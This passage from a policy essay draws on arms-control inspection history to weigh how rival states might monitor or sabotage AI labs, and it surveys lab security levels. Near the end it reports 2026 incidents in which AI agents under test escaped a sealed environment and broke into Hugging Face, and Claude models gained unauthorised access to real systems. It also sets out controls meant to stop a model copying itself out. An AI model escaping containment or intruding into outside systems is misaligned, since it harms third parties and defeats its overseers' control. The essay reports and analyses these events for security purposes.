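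The inspectors lived beside the plant, patrolled the perimeter and examined anything large enough to contain a banned missile, but they never went inside. This worked because a missile has to leave the factory before an army can use it. Inspectors at a data centre's gate could count chips going in and out, but they would miss research results, which can be sent over a cable.

The United States had no plant that made a comparable look-alike missile. To give Soviet inspectors an equivalent right, it offered them access to a factory in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. A team of 24 Americans reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna the same day. Monitoring Magna was of little use for verification, but the United States allowed it in exchange for access to Votkinsk. The treaty linked the two sites by ending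 both sides' monitoring rights if, after the first two years, the Soviet Union stopped making look-alike missiles for a year.

### When the Americans had to open their own plants

In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections on demand, with no right of refusal and no exempt sites. An official told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*) that the Soviets could in principle ask to visit CIA headquarters, and that the Americans would then ask to visit the KGB's. To the Americans' surprise, the Soviets accepted the principle. In April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough system than the United States was prepared for.

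American agencies then had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that in August the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy demanded that challenge inspections exclude places with sensitive intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections near their own bases. Reagan approved a much narrower proposal, which dropped the plan to station inspectors at missile plants.

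Officials also gave a technical reason, which was that Gorbachev had just agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, so the factories would have to close. But Votkinsk would stay open to make SS-25s, so the United States again demanded inspectors there. The dispute lasted until the final minutes of the negotiations in November. A senior American official told the Los Angeles Times (*San Diego Plant Apparently Included*, 1987) that the Soviets "thought we were just bluffing" and expected the Americans to drop the demand rather than admit Soviet inspectors to American plants.

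The fear of spying had some basis. In the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door*, a defector says Soviet visitors to American aircraft plants wore shoes with adhesive soles to collect metal filings, which revealed which alloys the builders used. Before an international visit to a Soviet chemical weapons depot at Shikhany, workers repaved roads and brushed over the ground so that nobody could take samples.

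American officials were still reluctant to accept inspections after the negotiations ended. At the December summit Marshal Sergei Akhromeev offered inspections to count the weapons on each bomber, and Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that." A week later he said that giving Soviet inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time was not in America's interests. Coe and Vaynman found similar private doubts about the inspections the United States proposed in 1964. Because the Soviets had refused inspections for decades, American officials could demand them without deciding how many they could accept. A government that calls for inspections of a rival's AI labs may likewise be less willing to open its own labs than its demands suggest.

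### Protecting secrets during an inspection

START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, settled the dispute over missile telemetry by requiring both sides to share nearly all of it and the information needed to interpret it. American officials therefore no longer had to say which measurements they needed. The sharing also revealed a good deal about missile design, which both sides were by then willing to accept.

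New START, which took effect in 2011, had no limit on the weight a missile could carry, so its verification depended less on telemetry. Each side shared telemetry from up to five test launches a year and chose which launches to share. This suggests that the limits in an AI agreement would largely determine which lab secrets inspectors have to see.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had to cover civilian chemical plants with trade secrets, as well as military bases. A member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. But the host can limit what the inspectors learn, under rules called "managed access". It can remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict chemical analysis to checking for banned substances, or ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of searching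 all of them. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it keeps hidden is unrelated to a violation.

Managed access is the closest of these precedents to what an AI lab would want, but governments have barely tested it in the hardest case, a challenge inspection. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Managed access also relies on lasting evidence, because a host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Chemical residues may survive that long, but a lab could delete a training log in seconds, and the evidence would be lost unless something outside the lab's control had already recorded it.

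### Why the Soviet position changed

According to Claim C, concealment makes spying fail, which drives rivals to agree on inspections. Soviet concealment did make the United States want inspectors, but the Soviet Union also refused to admit them, and that refusal prevented several agreements for a generation. Concealment also can't explain the timing, because SS-20s were just as mobile in 1983, when Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks, as in 1987, when the treaty was signed. It does help explain why the treaty contained so many inspections.

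One change was that Soviet leaders came to think they needed less secrecy. Egel and Vaynman write that earlier leaders had feared openness would endanger their authority at home as well as their military sites, because it might lead citizens to doubt the Soviet system. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits the change at Stockholm to Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator there, who overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Hotta does not consider the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 the decisive cause.

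Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, put more weight on trust. They argue that leaders accept intrusive inspections only if they expect the other side not to exploit them. Gorbachev and his advisers had come to see that Soviet forces gave the West real reasons for fear. From the Geneva summit of 1985 onwards, he came to believe that Reagan did not intend to attack, so reassuring Reagan seemed safe. Wheeler and colleagues call this trust necessary but not sufficient for the treaty. Soviet records fit their account imperfectly, since Gorbachev complained in 1987 that the Americans were trying to squeeze as much as possible out of him. But he might have trusted Reagan more than he trusted Reagan's negotiators.

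Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* uses archival records and a dataset of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that doubt about a rival's intentions can make an agreement possible. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in a treaty. Political upheaval in the rival country can make the government less sure, so an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with enough monitoring to catch the cheating it still fears. When Reagan's advisers met him in Miami in September 1987, they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. How much verification to demand was at the top of their list of unsettled issues.

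This explains American behaviour better than Soviet behaviour. Vaynman cites Soviet memos from late 1986 on Reagan's political troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal, but acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce. Alexander Yakovlev's February 1987 memorandum to Gorbachev points to a somewhat different motive, worry about running out of time more than uncertainty about American intentions. Yakovlev argued that Reagan was weak and had only two years left, so the Soviet Union needed to make a bold offer to get any agreement, and that the necessary concessions would not harm its security.

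The Soviet Union also had a direct military interest in the treaty. American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and according to the National Security Archive, the Soviet military supported the treaty for this reason, despite objections to giving up shorter-range missiles. This is some evidence that fear of attack can lead a rival to accept inspection, as supporters of MAIM hope. But the Soviet Union first responded to the missiles by leaving the talks, and the treaty came four years later, under a different leader.

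One case cannot show which of these causes mattered most, particularly since Gorbachev was central to nearly all of them. The timing is still discouraging for claim C, because about ten years passed between the first SS-20 deployments and the treaty. In an AI race, a rival might have only months between losing sight of a project and facing a decisive breakthrough.

### How long the access lasted

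The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s under INF inspection in May 1991. The treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, so the United States could not send inspectors when it accused Russia in 2013 of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 it displayed what it said was the missile's canister, but American officials stayed away and said that a display could not show the missile's range. The treaty ended that August.

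The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 revived Eisenhower's proposal, with more than 30 countries taking part. It limited the resolution of the cameras on surveillance flights, and every member could obtain the pictures. Egel and Vaynman say that these flights were critical to the American response to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, partly because the United States could share the images without revealing its intelligence sources. The United States accused Russia of violations and left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia left the following year.

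New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year in each country. Both governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return. According to a former INF inspector's opinion piece in ScheerPost (2022), Russia complained that the United States wanted access to Russian sites while denying Russian inspectors access to American ones. Reciprocity, which had made inspections acceptable at Votkinsk and Magna, now gave Russia a reason to refuse them. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would respect its numerical limits.

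In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to those limits for another year if the United States did too, but he did not offer to resume inspections. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without any agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years. President Trump called for a new and better treaty.

Negotiated inspections can therefore last long enough to complete a specific task, such as destroying a class of missiles, but they continue only as long as the host consents. Governments tend to withdraw consent when relations are bad, which is when their rivals most need reassurance. A state that expels inspectors at least gives a warning, but access can also stop for innocent reasons, as it did during the pandemic.

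The United States and Russia could manage without inspectors because each still had satellites to watch the other and enough protected weapons to retaliate. Rivals in an AI race might have no equivalent of either. If they had secured their labs against spies and saboteurs and relied on inspectors to reassure each other, losing the inspectors would leave them knowing less about each other than before they secured the labs, and with fewer ways to stop a project they feared.

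## Iraq and Iran: inspection under threat of sabotage

Foreign governments spied on and attacked the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Iran, and also wanted inspectors inside them. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, inspected each other's missiles without sabotaging them. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's programme, so the most relevant questions in both cases are what the target did after an attack and how much of the programme the attacker could still see.

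### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. French technicians worked at the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, was already inspecting it.

Defenders of the raid count it as a success because Iraq never replaced the reactor and still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who worked from Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons option before the raid, and that Saddam Hussein committed himself to a secret weapons programme afterwards. The new programme enriched uranium, which required no large foreign reactor and could be done in undeclared buildings.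 Both sides may be partly right, since the raid could have blocked the plutonium route for years while making Iraq try much harder to build a bomb with uranium.

Outsiders saw less of Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid on Osirak, though Iraq might have hidden the programme even without the raid. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq came very close to acquiring nuclear weapons before the Gulf War of 1991 while hiding the programme's extent and progress from the United States. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the complex where Osirak had stood and missed the secret work. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, American planners began the air war with two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty.

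### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check, with the IAEA handling the nuclear side, and kept sanctions in place until Iraq complied. Iraq had little choice after its defeat, but in June 1991 its soldiers still fired warning shots when inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment out of a base. In September they surrounded a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about the weapons programme.

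The inspectors destroyed far more chemical weapons than the bombing had. But Iraq kept hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one until 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. The inspectors needed that luck even though they had more access than any inspectors are likely to get in an American or Chinese AI lab.

UNSCOM depended on governments for experts and intelligence, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. This help also served American purposes. The United States was backing a covert campaign to overthrow Saddam at the time. Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

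Iraq faced an unusually severe trade-off between transparency and security. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places like these. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

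In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a compromise in which diplomats would accompany inspectors into eight presidential sites. Iraq began withdrawing cooperation in August. In December UNSCOM's chairman reported continued obstruction, the inspectors left, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included the Special Security Office and the troops who guarded Saddam. A few weeks later American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years.

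### The false certainty of 2003

During those years American intelligence agencies continued to judge that Iraq was pursuing banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the judgements of 1997, 1999 and 2002 rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden things so skilfully before that analysts expected to find little direct evidence, so finding none did not change their minds. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

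Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States invaded less than two weeks later.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones, and there would have been no war. They argue that thorough enough inspection was possible, because the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, managed it at modest cost during an insurgency. Their explanation of why Iraq obstructed inspectors is convincing, but their claim about the war is less so. Proof about Iraq's weapons might not have satisfied the United States, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and the invasion began while inspectors were at work and finding nothing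 decisive.

One suggested remedy is a third party that sees everything and tells the other side only whether the state has complied. UNSCOM was meant to work roughly this way. It failed partly because it relied on the United States for aircraft, staff and leads while the United States was trying to overthrow the Iraqi government. A body inspecting AI labs would face the same difficulty, since many of the people able to judge a training run work for one side's labs.

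### Natanz, Fordow and Stuxnet

Iran began burying its enrichment plants before anyone had attacked them. In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, with halls under several metres of earth and concrete. Such a plant uses thousands of centrifuges to concentrate the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need a concentration of a few per cent, and bombs about 90 per cent.

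A second plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France, whose intelligence agencies had been watching the construction, made it public. Iran said it had met its obligations under an older reporting rule. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains that the older rule required design information normally no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, whereas the modified rule requires it as soon as a government decides to build. An AI agreement would need a similar rule on when states must declare new data centres, and a loose one would let a state keep a site secret for years without breaking it.

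Iran told the IAEA in 2009 that it had built Fordow because of threats to bomb Natanz. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its nuclear programme, still gives that explanation in The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The threats don't explain why Iran kept the site secret, and American officials argued that Fordow was too small to fuel power stations but the right size for making bombs. Iran may have had both motives. Hendrycks and Khoja would see a state that refuses to negotiate and hardens its facilities as showing a sign of belligerence, but a government that expects an air raid has good reason to build underground, whatever else it is planning.

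Fordow's depth did not stop outsiders from monitoring it once they knew about it. IAEA inspectors first went in that October, and in November 2024 the agency still described Fordow and Natanz as under safeguards and regular inspection (IAEA, 2024). Fordow was both well protected against sabotage and open to inspectors for about fifteen years, which shows that a fortified site need not be hidden.

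Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges at Natanz. It changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, and it showed operators normal readings in the meantime. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that the worm destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Outsiders could make that estimate because IAEA inspectors were counting the machines.

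Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months, and its stock of enriched uranium continued to grow. Ivanka Barzashka, who analysed the inspection data, concluded in 2013 that Stuxnet had not been very effective and might even have benefited Iran in the long run. But it killed nobody, started no war and did not end inspections. It also can't have prompted Iran to build Fordow, which was already under construction. For supporters of MAIM, this makes Stuxnet the most encouraging episode in either country, even if the delay was short.

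### The 2015 deal and its collapse

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material, cut its installed centrifuges by about two thirds and stop enriching at Fordow for 15 years.

The access terms covered the whole supply chain. Inspectors could monitor uranium from the mines onwards for 25 years and the manufacture of key centrifuge parts for 20, as well as visiting the enrichment plants. This made a secret plant harder to run, because Iran would also have needed secret sources of ore and machines. If the IAEA wanted to see an undeclared site, Iran had up to 24 days to delay:

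- 14 days to reach an arrangement with the IAEA
- 7 days for a joint commission to decide, by at least five votes out of eight
- 3 days to carry out the decision

The European and American members had five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access. Nuclear material usually leaves traces for much longer than 24 days, so the delay mattered less than it would with a lab's training logs. The deal also partly addressed what had happened in Iraq by letting Iran keep out American inspectors, since it generally had to accept only inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations.

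Fordow is some evidence for claim C. Israel could not easily bomb the buried plant, which gave other governments a reason to bargain, and they got inspectors into it on better terms. But Iran was also under heavy sanctions and the threat of attack, and it had elected a president who wanted a deal, so nobody can say how much of the result was due to hardening. The agreement also came almost six years after Fordow was disclosed.

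President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them about a year later. Sabotage resumed in July 2020, when an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz. In November Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in Iran's past weapons work, was shot dead. Days later the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and, unless sanctions ended, less inspection. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit a wider range of sites. In April a power failure that Iran blamed on Israel damaged Natanz, and within days Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

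In June 2021 another attack damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and some of the IAEA's cameras there. Iran was slow to let inspectors replace them. That November the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, accused Iran of breaking a deal on access to the site, according to the Jerusalem Post. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it doesn't know how many machines Iran has made. The dispute over sanctions was probably the main reason Iran restricted access, but each act of sabotage gave Iranian opponents of inspection another argument.

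### The strikes of June 2025

In May 2025 the IAEA published an assessment of Iran's past conduct. It contained clear evidence of old violations but none of a current secret weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day and the visit never took place (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

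Fordow's halls were buried too deep for any Israeli bomb to reach, which kept the plant safe from Israel for years. Their depth eventually brought in the United States, the only country with a heavy enough bomb. On 22 June, American aircraft dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and also attacked Natanz and Isfahan.

The June 2025 strikes did far more physical damage than Stuxnet. The think tank that had estimated Stuxnet's effects estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the three sites (Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025)). But the uranium Iran had already enriched to 60 per cent probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. By the IAEA's usual measure, this was enough for about ten bombs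 if Iran enriched it further. A country can hide a few hundred kilograms of uranium much more easily than a hall full of centrifuges.

### What inspectors could see afterwards

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by November. But the UN had meanwhile restored its sanctions on Iran at the request of Britain, France and Germany. When the IAEA's board passed a resolution critical of Iran on 20 November, Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

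In February 2026 Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The IAEA stopped its work once more, and by December it had regained access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In September its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

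| | Just before the June 2025 strikes | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg estimated, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unknown |
| Natanz and Fordow | Regular inspections | No access, only satellite pictures |
| New plant at Isfahan | Declared, with a first visit planned | Exact location unknown |
| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 | No access |
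| Bushehr power plant | Regular inspections | Visited in June and September |

Satellites fill few of these gaps. Early in 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell what they were doing. Iran also kept working at Pickaxe Mountain, another tunnel complex. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes it as a possible place to rebuild the centrifuge programme. If Iran is using it for that, bombing has led it to bury more of its nuclear programme, as happened in Iraq after the attack on Osirak.

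The United States, which bombed Fordow, is now asking for inspectors to return there. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of Iran's uranium for a year and a half, meaning it no longer had an unbroken record of where the material was. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the four countries accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to access. Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), had already said in September, in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, that the loss of knowledge was a direct result of the war and that nobody could grant safe access while attacks continued.

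Each account is incomplete. The inspection visits in autumn 2025 show that Iran could readmit inspectors when it chose to, at least to undamaged sites. But the IAEA (2025) called the suspension of its work after the June attacks "inevitable".

Iran also says that attackers could use what inspectors learn to choose targets. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) replies that transparency is the surest protection against attack. Recent events don't support this, since Natanz and Fordow were under regular inspection when they were bombed. The public record doesn't show that inspectors' information guided the strikes, but after UNSCOM a government could reasonably worry about that possibility.

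The attackers may know more than the IAEA does. Israel clearly had excellent sources inside Iran in June 2025 and may still have them. The strikes also destroyed so much equipment that knowing little about what remains could be less dangerous than knowing everything about an intact programme. Still, Washington would be unlikely to spend diplomatic effort on getting inspectors back in if it were sure where the uranium was.

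### How far this applies to the United States and China

Iraq and Iran both made their programmes harder to reach when they were attacked or threatened, and in Iran that led first to talks and later to heavier force. Bombing ended inspection in Iraq in 1998 and in Iran in 2025. Quiet sabotage did less harm to inspection, although the attacks of 2020 and 2021 suggest that repeated sabotage does some. This fits MAIM's preference for the lower rungs of its escalation ladder, which include quiet sabotage, and it is a reason to worry about labs secure enough to block those milder options.

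Unlike China and the United States, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026, and they could accept strikes that only delayed its program because they could attack again. Each repeated attack on China or the United States would risk nuclear war, so an attacker would want the first strike to be decisive. Neither Stuxnet nor the bombing of Fordow was decisive. However, a country might be more reluctant to attack first if its own AI projects could be attacked in return.

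Inspection of AI projects would also lack the legal basis it had in Iraq and Iran. The Security Council imposed inspection on Iraq after a defeat, and Iran had accepted it by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China have made no comparable promise about AI, and each can veto any Security Council resolution to impose inspection. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre and China then refused access, the United States could not complain to an international board that China was breaking an obligation. It would have to spy or make concessions to regain whatever view of Chinese AI projects it had lost.

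A state that attacked a rival's AI project would badly need to see what remained of it. Model weights could survive an attack, as Iran's uranium did, because a lab can copy them to another site before or during the attack. A strike could destroy the chips and leave the attacker unsure whether the model still existed, where it was, and how soon the rival could find enough computing power to run it.

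## How well frontier labs are protected today

Anthropic says that no frontier lab, itself included, can yet keep out the most capable foreign states. Some of the defences that might do so take years to build, just as Iran spent years digging before its enrichment plants were hard to reach. Claims A and C are about labs that rivals can no longer see into or break into, so for now they mostly describe a possible future.

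### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for lab security comes from RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming that the victim had only the basic security of an average technology company. They then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks.

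| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One security specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
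| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest agencies | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5. The experts agreed much less about defending against states than about defending against weaker attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. SL5 is therefore an informed guess about what would be enough against those states. It may be too low, because many national security experts said the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public.

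To reach SL5, a lab would have to isolate its network and either write its own software or get it from extremely reliable suppliers, but AI researchers depend on many tools that volunteers maintain. In-house replacements would also have fewer users to find their flaws. The lab would need a new kind of hardware device that lets staff run a model without being able to read out its weights. RAND expects that keeping research ideas from the most capable states could also require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work.

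### The timetable for SL5

The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force has about 50 participants from labs, data centre operators, chip suppliers, government and security research. The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 contains 43 controls, written as additions to a catalogue of security measures that many high-security organisations already use. It concentrates on the work that takes longest, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and training an organisation to work differently. The aim is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which requires starting now. The task force hopes a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but the lab would need to have spent years preparing first.

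Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force with Philip Reiner, described some of the obstacles to SL5 in her 2025 talk *Security*. Government clearances take too long for the AI industry, and few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She also said it was an open question whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for customers. A company that depends on revenue from those customers would be reluctant to activate SL5 until it felt it had no choice. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

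The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, thinks that without such efforts labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

### Where the labs stand

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few working on parts of SL4. Some model weights were still on researchers' laptops. She stressed that this was her informal judgement. Labs have tightened their security since then.

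According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page document, Anthropic intends its protections for model weights to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. That would put Anthropic near SL3, though SL3 should also stop insiders. The company lists ten controls, including a cap on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It redacts its caveats about six of them, so outsiders can't judge how well those six work.

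Anthropic has also prototyped how its main work would run under "extreme security practices", according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026. The prototype mainly tested how much productivity staff would lose, and largely left out physical security. The company plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. In May, however, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

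The roadmap's dates suggest that security will come late. Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, or at least speed it up dramatically. It wants to finish most of a general hardening programme by July 2027, and the SL5 standard is targeted for 2028 or 2029. If these dates hold, an intelligence recursion could begin in a lab that a superpower can still break into. Supporters of MAIM might find that reassuring because rivals could still see inside the lab, but those rivals could also steal the model.

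OpenAI has described its recent security work at length without saying which attackers that work should be able to stop. Most of the 2026 evidence comes from the companies, which have good reasons to keep their weaknesses secret.

### Known thefts and leaks

Few thefts from AI labs are publicly known, and the documented ones mostly involve ideas. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of how the company designed its AI. It also cites a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026.

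Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model's weights leaked permanently. They cite press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Both companies had already shared the weights with selected outsiders, so neither leak shows that attackers can break into a well-guarded lab.

In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. The contractors got no weights, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out. But a foreign intelligence service with the same key could have tested the model to learn how capable it was, so a lab can keep its weights safe and still reveal its progress.

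A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers. Protecting weights does not prevent this. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese labs including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects weight theft to become more attractive as labs close off the easier routes.

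### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic then searched its own test records and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the models didn't have to escape from it. According to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months.

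These delays are some evidence of how long a spy might go unnoticed. If a lab needs a week to learn that its own agents have attacked another company, a careful intruder might stay hidden much longer. The comparison is loose, though, because both labs monitored some of their testing less closely than the work they considered most dangerous.

OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then restored this work piece by piece. The company says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now isolates risky work so that one compromised system should not give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent access rights.

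Anthropic made similar changes, listed in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

Anthropic started most of this security work in early April, before it knew about any of the incidents. It had concluded that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its use of AI agents had outgrown the old controls. The incidents then made the work more urgent. At OpenAI, they were a more direct cause of the work.

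### One set of defences for two problems

Many of these changes make it harder both for an AI system to escape and for a foreign intelligence service to steal or observe anything. The entries in the table are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | Effect on an AI system inside | Effect on a foreign service |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking outgoing traffic | Keeps agents off the internet and makes it harder for a model to copy itself out | Makes it harder to send home weights or internal records |
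| Fewer accounts with permanent access | Leaves agents fewer logins to misuse | Leaves hackers and insiders fewer logins to misuse |
| Isolated work environments | Confines an agent that misbehaves | Confines an intruder who has broken into one system |
| Central records of activity | Helps staff reconstruct what agents did | Helps staff spot intruders and disloyal colleagues |
| Scanning a model's internal activity | May catch a harmful plan early | Almost none |
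| Staff vetting | Almost none | Removes some informants |

By January 2027, Anthropic wants comprehensive records of its critical AI development, which AI systems would search for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)".

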